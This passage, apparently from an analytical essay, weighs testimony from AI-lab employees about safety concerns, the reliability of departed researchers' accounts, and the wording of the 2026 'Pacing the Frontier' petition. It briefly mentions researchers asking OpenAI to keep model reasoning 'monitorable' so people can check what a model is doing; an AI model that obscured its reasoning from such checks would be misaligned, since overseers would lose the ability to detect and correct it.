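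The researchers defend open speech more as "an essential safety mechanism" than as a right, which will persuade readers who need convincing that free speech is useful. They also ask OpenAI to preserve the "monitorability" of its models, meaning people's ability to check what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. They were not using technical language to avoid moral language, since they also appeal to OpenAI's mission and warn that "something truly catastrophic" could happen.

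The firings could help distinguish fear from muteness, because people can become frightened in a day while social habits change slowly. If staff raised far fewer safety concerns in OpenAI's internal channels in the weeks after 1 October, and its models had not suddenly become safer, fear would be the likely reason. OpenAI has the messages needed to check this.

### How far to trust people who left

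People who resign over safety are not typical employees. Those who raised a concern and got it fixed had less reason to leave, and those who never had a concern have none to discuss in interviews. Non-disparagement agreements would keep others from speaking publicly. The remaining witnesses are therefore likely to be people who cared a great deal and spoke up without success, and their accounts don't show that most employees who stay silent end up the same way.

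Several also have interests of their own. Miles Brundage, another of New York Magazine's interviewees, says companies shouldn't grade their own homework, and has founded an organisation that audits AI companies. He may have founded it because he believed this, but it still gives him an interest in the claim. Coxon's motives seem less self-interested. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the suspicion that warnings of doom are advertising, but it doesn't make his memory of 2023 more accurate.

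Coxon's memory is the harder problem, because he described his first years in the industry after the Hugging Face break-in and after his resignation had made him famous. He now thinks the work is a gamble with everyone's lives, so he may remember himself as more absent-minded than he was. He could also have been franker with colleagues than with the public. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, notes that he had never spoken publicly about his fears before, but that doesn't show what he said at work.

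Coxon's account is also hard to check against events. Fortune quotes Ian Krietzberg, a journalist who covers AI, as saying that Coxon exposed no specific wrongdoing and kept to broad ideas. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, but not fake.

Statements that people make while their view is changing are better evidence than later accounts. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast". Clark was describing a current doubt and still worked at OpenAI, so neither hindsight nor a grievance against a former employer can explain the post. It shows that a senior person had not asked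 the question before, perhaps because earlier models gave him less reason to.

Few of these witnesses discuss wording; they describe leaders, schedules and plans. Product or mission terms could have kept them from seeing or stating a risk without their noticing, so their silence about wording is weak evidence either way. However, there is a public record of who introduced one word, who adopted it and what people took it to mean.

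### "Pacing" instead of "pausing"

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories. They credit Wang with coining "pacing" but don't explain why she preferred it to "pausing" or "slowing down".

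According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reads this as a request for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, while NPR describes the same petition as calling for a slowdown. The word "pace" allows both readings.

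The main objection to the word "pace" is that outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise to "pace" AI development. They can check whether it has stopped or paused training, but a company is always moving at some pace, so the promise doesn't commit its leader to any particular speed. The petition's opening line is similarly soft. It states that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed", without stating what might happen instead or to whom.

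Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped shape the petition's language, and that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is unusual for an employer to help write a protest petition. Altman's remark alone does not show whether OpenAI made the demand milder, which would have to be checked against earlier drafts.

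If the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, "pause" would have been inaccurate, and "pacing" was a milder word for a milder demand rather than a euphemism. The word may also have made the subject easier to raise. Senior executives signed the petition, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz, who writes bluntly about the chance that "we will manage to not die", endorsed the full text and called it the most important open letter in years, so he evidently didn't think "pacing" had made the demand meaningless.

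Employees may have signed the petition as much because it accused nobody at their own firms of wrongdoing as because it used the word "pace". According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that no single company could realistically slow down alone, so they asked governments to act. Similarly, employees who cited company policy when refusing to pay for a boss's lunch avoided accusing the boss. The Hugging Face break-in had also just happened, which was another reason to sign. Isolating the effect of the word "pace" would have required sending half of these employees the same petition with "slow down" in its place.

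Public statements did not stay mild after the petition, which suggests that its mild word had not taken the place of blunter ones. Within six weeks Coxon had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. The petition may have made such statements easier by showing employees how many colleagues shared their worries. OpenAI's disclosures about its agents over the same weeks would also have encouraged plain speech, regardless of the petition's wording.
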